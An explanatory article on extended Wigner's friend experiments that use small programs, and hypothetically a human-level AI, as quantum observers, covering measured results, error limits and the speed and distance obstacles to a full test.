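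Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran four tiny programs as the observers, or "friends", on an IBM quantum computer. The simplest stores a measurement result and sets a switch based on it. Another measures a quantum bit and predicts what a second measurement will show after the bit is rotated by a known amount. The result stays the same with a probability of 3/4. The most elaborate program has two bits of memory and two more for a wallet, and it uses its first result to decide how much to bet on its second. The remaining program plays the same betting game but always bets the same amount.

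| Friend | S − 2 | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.465 | 80.8% |
| Guesser | 0.435 | 80.4% |
| Fixed bet | 0.378 | 79.7% |
| Variable bet | 0.306 | 78.8% |
| Ideal quantum prediction | 0.828 | 85.4% |

All four programs beat 75%, but the most elaborate one did worst. Before measuring the bit directly, Alice has to undo everything the program has done, and errors are more likely with a longer program. Errors in reading the friend's memory also weaken the result. If Alice misreads it in a fraction ε of the runs, the maximum value of S − 2 allowed by the assumptions rises from 0 to 4ε. The variable bettor's result would therefore stop counting as a violation if she misread about 7% of its answers.

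These programs are too simple to raise concerns about their feelings: the experimenters worked out the betting policy beforehand, so the bettor doesn't calculate the odds. "Alice" and "Bob" were parts of the same chip, and their random choices came from other bits on that chip, so the experiment did not rule out signals between them. Laux and Cavalcanti present the experiment as a first step and say that, although AI has advanced remarkably, quantum computers lag far behind what the full experiment needs.

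Speed is a large part of the problem. Using figures from the original proposal, Jones and Müller suppose that an ordinary computer could run a human-level AI at the speed of human thought, with about 10¹⁵ bits of memory. Error-corrected quantum operations would be about ten million times slower, and building the required operations out of simpler ones would slow the AI by another factor of a thousand. A thought that takes a person one second would take the AI 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years.

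The slower the AI thinks, the farther apart Alice and Bob also have to be. No signal should be able to reach Alice with Bob's choice before she finishes, and she has to wait for the AI's whole thought to be reversed. According to a NASA study, *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), they would need to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon, a distance light covers in about 1.3 seconds. If the reversal took 300 years, by the same reasoning they would need to be hundreds of light-years apart.

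Both the computer and the AI nevertheless appeared technically feasible within the next few decades, according to the NASA study, but *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future. Cavalcanti is more hopeful about intermediate versions, and FQxI's *Schrödinger's A.I. Could Test the Foundations of Reality* suggests that physicists might learn something interesting from an AI well below human level.

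Freya's experiment should be possible much sooner if she is a program, because copying and merging her doesn't require a quantum computer. Jones and Müller estimate that running about ten copies would slow an ordinary computer by a factor of not much more than 100.
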